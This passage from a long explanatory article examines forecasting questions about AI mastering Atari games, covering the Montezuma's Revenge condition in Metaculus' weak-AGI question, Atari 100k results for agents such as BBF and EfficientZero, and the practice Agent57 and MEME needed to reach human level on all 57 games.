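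Forecasters might reasonably have put some probability on past dates in case someone had already succeeded unnoticed, because a site can settle a question retroactively, using the date when a system was first described. But a quarter seems like a lot of probability to put on an unnoticed success.

The crowd was also small, with 58 forecasters in December 2024, 59 in the March copy on Metaculus and 62 by November. With so few people, a handful of changed forecasts can move the median by months. This may be why the median jumped between March and May, from June 2025 to January 2026.

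There are also reasons to expect slow progress on the task itself. Atari 100k, the usual test for short learning budgets, allows 3.7 times as much practice and doesn't include Montezuma's Revenge. A lab can therefore improve sample efficiency for years without producing a result on this question.

In the latest available copy, from November 2025, the question was open, with a closing date in 2035. The median date has since passed, but we don't know the question's current status, so we can't count the forecast as right or wrong.

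### Twenty-four rooms in 100 hours

The other time-limited target is one condition in a much more popular question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on Metaculus on 18 January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
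- Score at least 90% on a set of Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

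The system must also be "unified", which rules out four separate programs bundled together. For example, it should be able to report on its progress while it plays.

A budget of 100 hours is 200 times as long as the half-hour budget, but only about a ninth of the time DQN had for each game. The system has to visit all 24 rooms, and its score doesn't matter. Stanley and Clune note that a player can finish the first level without visiting every room, so a system could beat the human scoring record and still fail this condition.

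The phrase "the equivalent of" real-time play suggests that the limit applies to game time. If so, time spent computing while the emulator is paused doesn't count, and the play time of parallel copies has to be added together. It is harder to judge how to count play from saved positions. Suppose a system explores the level in two hours of play by loading saved positions, but would need 45 times as long if it had to replay its route each time. Its play time could be counted as either two hours or 90, and a somewhat slower system could be within the limit on one count and far over it on the other.

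A system's developers can settle the question with a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The resolution date is when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes later.

Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recorded the forecast a year after the question opened, and later copies of the question show how the forecast changed. Metaculus' list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence) has the most recent figure, from 26 July 2026.

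| Date | Median forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | Astral Codex Ten |
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | Metaculus' list of AGI questions |

At some point between the first two rows, the Metaculus median was earlier than any of these. The median stood at 18 October 2025 when someone opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

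The median forecast date was about 24 months away in October 2025 and about 25 months away in July 2026, so it got no closer in those nine months, although general models improved quickly. The figures fit a forecaster who gives success the same chance every month. They would also fit a crowd that expects the capability soon but doubts that anyone will submit it for judgment.

The half-hour target allows far less practice, yet forecasters expected it to be met earlier. In autumn 2025 its median was April 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weakly general AI. The dates are compatible because weakly general AI also requires three other abilities and a unified system. But if "learn to play" means anything close to exploring all 24 rooms, the half-hour forecasters expected the game to be solved well before weakly general AI arrived. That is hard to reconcile with the view that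 the game is the main reason the weakly general AI question remains open. About 60 people made one forecast and about 1,700 made the other, so the two groups may simply have disagreed.

The weakly general AI date is a forecast of when the listed conditions will be met, though people often quote it as a forecast of AGI. One of the conditions involves Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game that few AI researchers now work on.

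### Whether anyone will run the test

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an undated blog post, argues that AI systems long ago mastered the exam, the pronoun problems and the Turing test, and that Montezuma's Revenge is the last obstacle. To examine this remaining condition, the author tested Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a computer through its screen. The author built a simple platform game, made its objects easy for Operator to see and asked it to play.

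Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool but got stuck on a ladder, apparently because it couldn't see that it was slowly moving up. It finished after about ten minutes and several hints, including an instruction to keep pressing "up". The author admitted that Operator struggled with the actual game but concluded that it met the original intention of the Montezuma's Revenge condition. That conclusion is too generous, because the condition specifically tests play from the screen, which the author had made easier.

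GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a much stronger candidate. An aggregator site listed a video from that month of Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge, but no first-hand account of the run has turned up. The video alone can't show whether the model received only the screen image, how many hours it had played beforehand or whether it visited all 24 rooms. Such details can easily disqualify a run. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that when a hobbyist had Astra play Portal that month, the software paused the game while the model thought and gave it the character's position as well as screenshots. The pauses might be acceptable under a limit on game time, but the position data would break the rule about visual inputs.

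Astra's prior knowledge of the game does not clearly disqualify it. The SAT condition limits how many past exams a system may have trained on, but the game condition has no similar rule about walkthroughs or maps. A model that has read where every key is could still "learn" the game in under 100 hours of play, just as a person might with a guidebook. A strict judge could object that the model had already learned the layout, and the outcome could then depend on the three-person vote.

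A lab has little scientific reason to run the test. Go-Explore passed the human scoring record in 2018, and a famous old game with published solutions is a poor way to show that a model can handle something new. One commenter on another Manifold market, *Will a single model achieve superhuman performance on all OpenAI gym environments*, tried to put a number on this kind of reluctance. The market covered a large collection of standard training tasks that includes Montezuma's Revenge. The commenter guessed that a lab could train such a model but gave only a 20% chance that one would train on every task. Allowing a 25% chance that someone got there another way, plus 10% for anything overlooked, the estimate came to

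0.20 + (0.80 × 0.25) + 0.10 = 0.50

Even someone who thought the feat was possible gave it only a 50% chance, because the tasks were too tedious for anyone to bother with all of them.

Testing an AI on Montezuma's Revenge alone takes far less work than testing it on a whole collection of tasks, and it doesn't require a lab. A hobbyist with access to a strong model could connect it to an emulator, give it only the screen as input, and log the hours played and rooms visited. Around 1,800 people have forecast the date of weakly general AI, so a clean run would attract interest. But it would settle only the game condition. The same system would still have to pass a formal Turing test, which also takes time and money to organise, and AI companies have little to gain from a model that convinces judges it is human.

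## Atari games after two hours of practice

Atari 100k provides the fullest record of what agents can learn from a fixed amount of play. Many teams have published results on it since 2019, while hardly anyone tests how far an agent gets in half an hour of Montezuma's Revenge.

An agent starts with an untrained network and practises one game for 100,000 steps. The researchers then test it, often on 100 plays of that game, and start again with a new untrained agent for each of the other 25 games. They usually repeat the whole process from about five random starts. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory.

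Papers summarise the human-normalized scores in four main ways:

- The mean is the average over the 26 games.
- The median is the score halfway between the 13th and 14th games when they are ranked.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) pools all runs of all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Five runs of 26 games make 130 runs, so it averages about 65 of them.
- The last is a count of the games in which the agent beats the human reference.

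### From 14% to human level in two years

Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark with SimPLe (2019), an agent that learned to predict the next screen images from its own actions. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives SimPLe's median score as 14.4%. Other researchers soon got comparable results by retuning Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN and does not predict screen images. Part of the early shortfall therefore came from settings that suited long training runs.

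Two years after SimPLe, Ye and colleagues reported a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% for EfficientZero, which plans ahead inside a learned model of the game. DQN has a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much play. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reached an IQM above 100% without planning. Their agent, BBF, is descended from DQN and chooses actions directly from its value estimates.

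Later agents either learn a model of the game or build on BBF. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) both improve learned models by focusing them on whatever changes on the screen. MeanQ-BBF combines five BBF learners. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent designed to prevent runaway value estimates, listed below as "stabilized Q-learning".

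| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | – | 14.4% | – | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194.3% | 109.0% | at least 100% | – |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 112.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 9 |
| BBF (2023) | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% | 12 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 145.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 11 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 156.6% | 71.3% | – | 13 |
| EASimulus (2026) | 181.8% | 77.3% | 100.4% | 12 |
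| NASDAQ (2026) | 93% | 34% | 42% | – |
| MeanQ-BBF, reduced setting (2026) | 200% | 76% | 96% | 10 |
| Stabilized Q-learning (2026) | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% | 14 |

The rows for DreamerV3, BBF and DIAMOND use the figures that Chen and colleagues list. The game count for DyMoDreamer and all the MeanQ-BBF figures except the IQM are calculated from the per-game scores in each method's paper.

The median rose from 14% to 109% between 2019 and 2021, and none of the later agents in the table exceeds 109%. Several recent papers claim records, but only against a selected group of agents. Zhang and colleagues call a mean of 156.6% the state of the art, although EfficientZero and BBF had higher reported means. They left those two out to compare world models, the learned models in which an agent can practise. Peng and colleagues claim the first superhuman IQM for an agent that learns a model, but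 they exclude agents that search ahead. The claim would fail if they included them, because Schwarzer and colleagues credit EfficientZero with an IQM of at least 100%. Chen and colleagues report the highest median in their comparison, which also omits EfficientZero. None of the three comparisons includes EfficientZero V2, the 2024 successor to EfficientZero.

Small differences between rows mean little. DreamerV3's reported IQM is 49% in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, 52% in the one by Peng and colleagues, who used a reimplementation, and 54% in *NASDAQ*. That five-point spread for one agent is twice the 2.5-point gap between BBF and stabilized Q-learning.

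NASDAQ's scores are low partly because its network is about one-fortieth the size of DreamerV3's and the method is also meant for simulated robots.

### More learning from each step

BBF gets more out of two hours of play mainly by studying the same play many more times. Like DQN, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* on screen *s*. An update takes one remembered step, in which the agent received reward *r* and then saw screen *s*′, and moves the estimate towards

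*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Each DQN update moves the network's estimate of an action's value toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. Updates need no new play, so researchers can choose how many to make per step, which is called the replay ratio. DQN's replay ratio is 0.25, which would give 25,000 updates in 100,000 steps. BBF's is 8, which gives 800,000. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per step, but each uses a batch of memories eight times as large as BBF's, so it reuses its experience about as heavily.

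With so many updates, the network tends to fit its first few minutes of play too closely and then adapts poorly. Chen and colleagues describe how its estimates can also become inflated after a rewarded action. The update raises the estimate for that action, and because the next screen looks similar, the estimate for the same action on that screen rises too. The max in the formula then tends to select that action again, which raises the first estimate further. If the agent keeps replaying one such step, the estimate approaches *r*/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, even if the action earns that reward only once. Their agent prevents this by excluding the same action from the update's max immediately after a reward.

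BBF's main defence against overfitting is to partly reset its network every 40,000 updates, or about five and a half minutes of play. This happens nearly 20 times in a run. Each reset sets the last layers to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. BBF keeps its stored experience, so the network relearns from everything the agent has seen.

Two other settings change during the first 10,000 updates after each reset. Each update at first adds up the actual rewards over ten steps and estimates the rest, and the number of steps gradually falls to three. Using more steps speeds up learning but makes the final estimates less accurate. γ also rises from 0.97 to 0.997. At 15 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one at the start and about 64% at the end, so the agent learns short-term consequences first.

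These measures allow BBF to use a much larger network, with 15 layers at four times the usual width. Without them, the performance of SR-SPR, the agent BBF is based on, collapses as its network grows. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, widening BBF from about 39 million to 210 million parameters cut its IQM from 84% to 72%. MeanQ-BBF has nearly as many parameters (195 million) but divides them among five learners, each with its own memory. Averaging the learners' estimates cancels some of their individual errors, and the IQM rises to 96%.

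BBF also trains its network to predict its own internal description of upcoming screens. This gives the network something to learn from at every step, even though rewards can be rare in two hours of play. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed this task, performance dropped substantially. EfficientZero uses a very similar task.

### Practising in imagination and searching ahead

A world model predicts how the game would respond to an action, including the next screen or a compressed description of it, the reward, and often whether the game would end. Once the model is good enough, the agent can practise inside it, and this practice doesn't count towards the 100,000 steps allowed in the real game. DyMoDreamer uses real games to train its model but learns to play entirely from imagined ones.

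A model can predict almost the whole picture correctly and still miss a small detail that matters in the game. The ball in Pong can be a single pixel, so losing it barely affects the image's average error. DyMoDreamer compares each frame with the one before, marks the pixels that changed along with their surroundings, and gives the model those regions as a separate input. Without this extra input in its memory, the model scored 12,536 instead of 20,972 in Road Runner and 18.5 instead of 20.9 in Pong.

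The comparison with other agents is less reliable, because most of the apparent gain in Pong may come from differences between implementations. Zhang and colleagues list DreamerV3, the agent they built on, at −4, and their own agent's score is nearly perfect. But the version of DreamerV3 that Peng and colleagues ran scored 17.1.

EfficientZero uses its model to look ahead before each move. It is based on MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, and works as follows:

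- One network turns the screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- A second network predicts the next hidden state for a possible action, along with the reward.
- The program builds a tree of possible futures, choosing which branch to extend by weighing promising actions against neglected ones.
- After a fixed number of extensions, the actions it examined most often become the preferred moves.
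- Training then teaches the network to suggest those moves immediately, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

To choose a branch, the program takes the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the probability that the network gives the action before any search, *n* is how many times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries across all actions from that state, and *c* is a weight that grows slowly with *N*. Suppose *N* is 16 and *P* is 25%. The second term equals *c* before the search has tried the action but only *c*/8 after seven tries, and then the search will choose the action again only if its estimated value is good.

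MuZero performed poorly with so little data, so Ye and colleagues made three changes. The first was to add the prediction task that EfficientZero shares with BBF, which compares each predicted state with the state computed from the real next screen. MuZero learned its model only from rewards, values and moves, which provide just a few numbers per step.

The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, so it doesn't have to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. When a Pong player is badly out of position, for example, it is easy to see that the point is lost but hard to say on which frame the ball will pass. The third change deals with old memories, which record moves made by a weaker version of the agent. EfficientZero keeps the actual rewards from those memories but uses its current model to estimate what would follow.

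### What two hours of play costs in computation

The agents differ widely in how much computing they need. The figures below are for one run of one game. Schwarzer and colleagues report the figures in the first four rows, and Zhang and colleagues report those in the last.

| Agent | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs and about 512 processor cores | 8.5 hours | 34 |
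| IRIS, a world-model agent | half an A100 GPU | 1 week | 84 |
| SR-SPR, replay ratio 16 | a quarter of an A100 | 24 hours | 6 |
| BBF, replay ratio 8 | half an A100 | 10 hours | 5 |
| DyMoDreamer | one RTX 4090 GPU | 5.5 hours | 5.5 |

The GPU-hours are only roughly comparable because the cards differ, and they leave out EfficientZero's 512 processor cores. A full test of 26 games with five runs each would take about 650 GPU-hours for BBF and 4,420 for EfficientZero, which is a practical reason teams rarely rerun EfficientZero.

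Further gains have required much more computation. MeanQ-BBF takes 8.11 times as much to train as BBF for 12 more points of IQM. Each of its five learners uses all five to compute a target, which takes 25 evaluations where BBF needs one. Both agents ran at a replay ratio of 2 to save computing. MeanQ-BBF's 96% therefore improves on BBF at that ratio but is still lower than the 104.5% listed for BBF at its full replay ratio.

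None of the five agents in the cost table would finish two hours of practice within two hours of real time. BBF needs more than five hours of computing for each hour of play, so after two hours it would have completed only about a fifth of its practice.

### One set of runs, several verdicts

Whether an agent has reached human level can depend on the choice of average. DyMoDreamer's mean human-normalized score is 156.6%, but its median on the same runs is 71.3%, because high scores on some games raise the mean.

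Three games supply more than half of the total behind DyMoDreamer's mean score: Boxing (about 780% of the human reference), Krull (752%) and Gopher (612%). The other 23 games average only 84%. The agent gets 1% in Seaquest and does slightly worse than random play in Chopper Command. Scores this low lower the mean much less than the highest scores raise it, because random play is only 100 percentage points below the human reference, while the Boxing score is about 680 points above it.

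The median has a different weakness, in that one game could move it from below human level to above. DyMoDreamer beats the human reference in 13 of the 26 games, and none of its scores falls between 40% (Battle Zone) and 113% (Kung Fu Master). The median is the midpoint of that gap, about 76% when calculated from the published game averages. The paper gives 71.3% without explaining the difference. The median would rise to about 115% if the agent played Battle Zone as well as it plays Pong, and fall to 40% if it played Kung Fu Master only as well as Battle Zone.

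The IQM is steadier because it averages many results and ignores the extremes. Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Calculated from their average score for each game, it is roughly 81%, but this is an approximation because a proper IQM uses the individual runs.

If a forecasting question asked when an agent would reach "human level on Atari 100k", DyMoDreamer would qualify by its mean score but not by its median or IQM. BBF would qualify by its mean and IQM but not by its median, and it beats the human in only 12 games. An agent can have an IQM above 100% while beating the human in fewer than half the games, because some of the runs in the middle half score well over 100% and offset those below 100%.

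The mean can also hide an improvement. It rose only from about 197% for the reduced BBF to 200% for MeanQ-BBF, while the IQM rose from 84% to 96%. The Breakout score fell from 342 to 187, but BBF was already far above the human there. MeanQ-BBF improved in games of medium difficulty such as Battle Zone and Chopper Command, and those improvements matter more for a forecast about broad competence than another hundred points in Breakout.

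### The games that two hours did not cover

Schwarzer and colleagues point out that an IQM of 100% leaves a lot unsolved. When they wrote in 2023, no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, the most games on which any agent reached human level was 14. A forecasting question that required human level on all 26 games would still be open on these results, while one that required a median score of 100% could have resolved in 2021.

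To measure the remaining shortfall, researchers use the optimality gap, which counts how far each result is below 100% and gives no credit for going above it:

optimality gap = average of max(0, 1 − human-normalized score)

An agent at human level in every game would score 0. Peng and colleagues report 0.394 for EASimulus, an average shortfall of 39 percentage points, even though its IQM is just over 100%.

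The shortfall is concentrated in particular games. The score tables for DyMoDreamer, EASimulus and MeanQ-BBF cover 14 different agents, and in 11 games none matches the human reference. The best score in Seaquest is about 1,600 points against the human's 42,055, and the best in Alien is about 1,200 against 7,128. The tables omit EfficientZero and the full-strength BBF, so there may be fewer than 11 games in which every agent falls short.

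Atari 100k also covers only 26 of the 55 games in the wider collection that Schwarzer and colleagues used. They found the other 29 significantly harder for BBF. Tuning BBF to the 26 does not seem to be the reason, since DQN, whose designers never used Atari 100k, also does worse on the 29, and most of BBF's design choices helped even more there. Sticky actions made little difference.

On all 55 games with sticky actions, BBF performs roughly as well after two hours of practice as DQN does after 256 hours. Elsewhere the researchers say BBF approximately equals DQN with 500 times as much data, which is DQN's full 926 hours. By either comparison, BBF is more than 100 times as sample-efficient as DQN. As a harder target for the same two hours, the researchers propose matching the final performance of Rainbow, which trained for as long as DQN.

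They also suggest tests with much less practice. After 50,000 steps, or 56 minutes, a reduced BBF had already passed the 100,000-step results of several other agents. Their learning curves also show results at 20,000 steps, which is close to the 20 minutes in the AI Impacts survey question, though they compare agents with the professional tester, not novices.

### What parity with a person shows

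A person and an agent with the same score after two hours may have learned different amounts, because the person began with knowledge from outside the game.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. People played a simple platform game, then versions with the same rules but altered graphics, in which objects no longer looked like what they were or did not stand out from the background. Removing some of these cues raised the time people needed to finish from about two minutes to more than 20. General expectations were especially important, for example that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

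Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how people improve at four Atari games. In sessions of about 15 minutes, players learned to do well within minutes, while the leading agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. Two of the games, Frostbite and Amidar, are also in Atari 100k. In both, all 14 agents in those score tables still score below the human reference after nearly two hours. The best agent score in Amidar is 292, compared with 1,720 for the human reference.

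The two studies imply that the length of the time budget affects whether the person or the agent scores higher. A person's prior knowledge helps most at the start, when an untrained agent is still pressing buttons at random. An agent that matches a person after two hours could be far behind after 15 minutes. Results from Atari 100k therefore can't be scaled down to forecast a 20-minute or 30-minute target, even though the games are the same.

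One reply is that the agent's ignorance makes parity more impressive. In the two hours the tester spent improving at the game, the agent also had to learn what the objects are and what the joystick does. If losing prior knowledge slows a person tenfold, as the experiment by Dubey and colleagues roughly suggests, someone without it would need about 20 hours to match the tester, and an agent that does so in two hours would be learning about ten times as fast as that person. The factor could be much larger or smaller for Atari, though, because it comes from a single small game whose players still understood what a game is and how to explore one.

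The reply is good as a claim about how efficient the learning algorithm is, but weaker as a claim that agents learn as people do, because the agents have advantages of their own. BBF makes 800,000 updates while replaying its two hours of play, which no person could do. Researchers also supply some knowledge through the design. They choose settings after many earlier runs on the same games, and none of that play counts towards the budget. Sometimes they adjust the agent for a single game. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting all the way across a road, which random moves almost never achieve, so Zhang and colleagues made their agent choose moves much less randomly in that game alone.

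The agent also starts each new game from nothing, while a person who has played 25 Atari games brings that experience to the 26th. Atari 100k doesn't measure how much earlier games help with later ones. Forecasting when AI will learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do would require a test that lets the agent keep what it learned before.

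## All 57 Atari games with no limit on practice

Atari 100k fixes the amount of practice and measures the score, but a test can also fix the score and measure how much practice an agent needs to reach it. For the standard collection of 57 Atari games, the usual target is the human reference score in every game, with no limit on practice.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, argue that a tight budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore, because an agent is unlikely to learn anything useful about the hard ones in two hours. Meeting a target that covers all 57 games depends on how well the agent plays those hard games.

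### How Agent57 learned the hardest games

By 2020, the best agents beat the human reference in just over 50 games and learned almost nothing in some of the others. MuZero had a mean score above 5,600%, but in Venture it did no better than random play. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) traces such failures to two problems. In games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent may need hundreds of actions to get its first reward. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its much earlier moves added time.

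Agent57 deals with the first problem by adding a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

novelty bonus = novelty within the current game × lifelong novelty

The agent measures novelty within a game by comparing each screen with a memory of those it has already seen in that game. It measures lifelong novelty with random network distillation and keeps this factor between 1 and 5. Because the factor never falls below 1, the agent can still earn a bonus for a familiar room in each new game. This should help with the weakness that Stanley and Clune suspected in earlier novelty bonuses, where an agent loses its reason to return to a half-explored area.

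A bonus for novelty can also lower an agent's score. In Surround, a player who traps the opponent scores a point and goes back to the starting position, so an agent rewarded for seeing new screens earns more of that bonus by never winning. Never Give Up, the agent that Agent57 extends, played Surround about as badly as a random player. Agent57 estimates the game reward and the novelty bonus with two separate networks, and this change alone brought the Surround score close to the maximum.

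Agent57 also learns 32 policies (rules for choosing actions) at once. Each policy *j* maximises

game reward + β*ⱼ* × novelty bonus

where β*ⱼ* is zero for the greediest policy and largest for the most curious one. The policies also differ in γ, the weight on later rewards. It ranges from 0.99, the value DQN used, to 0.9999, with the high values going to the greedy policies. At 0.9999, a reward 11 minutes away counts for as much as one seven seconds away did for DQN, which makes it possible to learn from a penalty at the end of a ski run.

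A controller decides which policy to use. Before each game, it picks the policy with the highest value of

average recent score + *c* / √*n*

where *n* is how often it has recently tried that policy and *c* is a constant. "Recent" means the last 160 games. During training it also picks a policy at random half of the time, so it can notice when a neglected one has improved. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a far-sighted policy. In Gravitar, it began with curious, short-sighted policies and moved to greedier ones later. R2D2, an older agent, could also beat the human reference in Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but this setting made it unstable in the other games.

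### Forty-one years of practice

Agent57 passed the human reference in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play per game. The remaining games included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames:

78 billion frames / 60 frames a second = 1.3 billion seconds ≈ 41 years

That is 41 years of playing Skiing day and night, about 180,000 times as long as the human tester practised. With 256 copies of the game running in parallel at normal speed, this much play would take about two months.

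Skiing took so long partly because its human reference score is unusually hard to match. Random play scores about −17,098, the tester scored −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so the tester covered about 92% of the distance from random play to a perfect score.

An agent could pass without staying above the human reference, because Badia and colleagues averaged the scores of six training runs and reported the highest average at any point in training. A forecasting question about how much practice an agent needs to reach a score should specify whether reaching it once is enough.

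### The same standard in 75 days

Kapturowski and colleagues aimed to reach the same target with less play. Their agent, MEME, passed the human reference in all 57 games within 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play.

| Agent | Games above the human reference | Frames per game | Play time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 2021 version | 49 | 200 million | 39 days |
| MEME | 54 | 200 million | 39 days |
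| MEME | 57 | 390 million | 75 days |
| Agent57 | 51 | 5 billion | 2.6 years |
| MuZero, original version | 51 | 20 billion | 10.6 years |
| Agent57 | 57 | 78 billion | 41 years |

The "200x" in the paper's title is 78 billion divided by 390 million, the numbers of frames Agent57 and MEME needed in their slowest games. Agent57's slowest game was Skiing, but MEME needed 721 times fewer frames there, or about 108 million, so its slowest was a different game. The improvement was smallest in Road Runner, at 9 times. Over all games, the average was 63 times and the median was 35. The median is a better guide to how much practice MEME saves in a typical game.

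Two systems in the table, DQN and MEME, each trained for 200 million frames. DQN beat its tester in fewer than half of the 49 games it played, while MEME beat the reference in 54 of 57.

### Where the savings came from

MEME keeps the main parts of Agent57's approach to exploration, including the novelty bonus, the 32 policies and the controller. It needs less practice than Agent57 mainly because it learns more from what it has already played.

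The most important change concerns the targets for the agent's value estimates. Like DQN, Agent57 calculates these targets with an older copy of its network, because learning is unstable when the targets shift with every update. But this slows learning after the agent finds a rare reward, because the estimates for earlier moves can't fully reflect the reward until the program refreshes the copy.

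MEME instead calculates targets with the current network. It skips an update if the current estimate is already too far from the older copy's estimate and the update would move it further away. For example, if the older copy's estimate is 10, the allowed difference is 2 and the current estimate is 13, MEME skips an update towards 20 but makes one towards 8.

The other main changes are:

- MEME trains all 32 policies on every game it plays. Agent57 trained only the policy that had played the game.
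- It learns from longer stretches of remembered play. Agent57's method gives little weight to what happened after a move that the agent would no longer choose, while MEME continues past such a move if it was nearly as good as the best one.
- It learns a smoothed version of its own policy, because the action with the highest estimated value can change from one update to the next.
- It rescales errors so that policies with large rewards don't dominate the training.
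- It uses a deeper network and replays its experience more often.

Kapturowski and colleagues tested the changes by removing them one at a time in eight games. Performance fell most when they went back to targets from the older copy, without the check on updates, and least when they removed the rescaling. They measured performance by the area under each learning curve, which combines learning speed with final score, so the results don't show how many frames each change saved.

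They also used these eight games, which include Skiing, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, to choose MEME's settings. Some of MEME's advantage in the hardest games may therefore come from settings that suit those games particularly well. The 390 million frames don't include any of the play used for this tuning.

### Discovered skills and physical consoles

The newest results, from October 2026, cover only the ten games that Badia and colleagues singled out as especially challenging. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained an agent called Wayfarer for 200 million frames on each. An option is a skill, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, that the agent can choose as a single decision. Wayfarer discovers its options without using the score. One network identifies features of the game that change slowly and that the agent can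 influence, such as which part of a map the character is in. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one option that increases it and another that decreases it. A separate network then learns when to use an option and when to press a single button.

In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions with single buttons but only a handful with options. In Private Eye, Wayfarer learned an option that steers the detective to a gun, an important item that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach. It learned this after 6% of the training, or about 56 hours of play. Some options that Wayfarer learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms it had never seen. Reusing options this way would be valuable under a short learning budget, although Lintunen and Machado describe these examples as anecdotal. Their firmer evidence is a comparison after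 100 million frames, in which learning options raised the median score 2.5-fold and the mean 1.2-fold.

Wayfarer did not reduce the practice needed to reach human level in all 57 games. Its mean human-normalized score was 0.54, its interquartile mean 0.65 and its median 0.69, so it was below the human reference score in about half of the ten games. In Pitfall!, it never scored above zero. After the same number of frames, MEME missed the reference score in only about three of the 57 games, so it must have reached it in about seven or more of these ten.

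The comparison is a bit unfair to Wayfarer, which learns from a single copy of the game, while MEME builds on a system in which many copies run at once. Lintunen and Machado found that Wayfarer outperformed Rainbow and IQN, which also learn from one copy, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which uses several.

An agent with only one machine to practise on can't save time by playing many copies of a game at once. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a physical set-up in which a camera films the game on a separate computer and the agent plays through an emulated keyboard. DQN trained directly on this equipment reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps. Because the game runs only at normal speed on such equipment, MEME's practice would take at least 75 days, and Agent57's would take longer than the equipment would last.

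### How good the human tester was

All of these results use the scores of a tester who had practised each game for about two hours as the human baseline. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde compared the tester's scores with world records, which they found for 58 of 61 games. On a scale where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%.

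The tester was also much closer to the record in some games than in others. The last column below is calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Game | Human tester | World record | Tester's progress from random play to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 0.4% |
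| Atlantis | 29,028 | 10,604,840 | 0.06% |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

"Human level in all 57 games" therefore means near-perfect play in Skiing but play barely better than random in Video Pinball. The 41 years that Agent57 needed depended heavily on one person's score in Skiing.

Toromanoff and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, for 200 million frames per game. They tested the agents under three different limits on game length and rescaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the world record was 100%.

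| Longest test game | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, games above the record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Both 2019 agents scored far below the world record in most games under every limit. Later agents are much better. Agent57's median score is 1,933% of the tester's level, compared with about 200% for the original Rainbow. But 1,933% is still less than half of the median world record, so Agent57 probably remained below the record in many games.

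### Five minutes, 30 minutes or no limit

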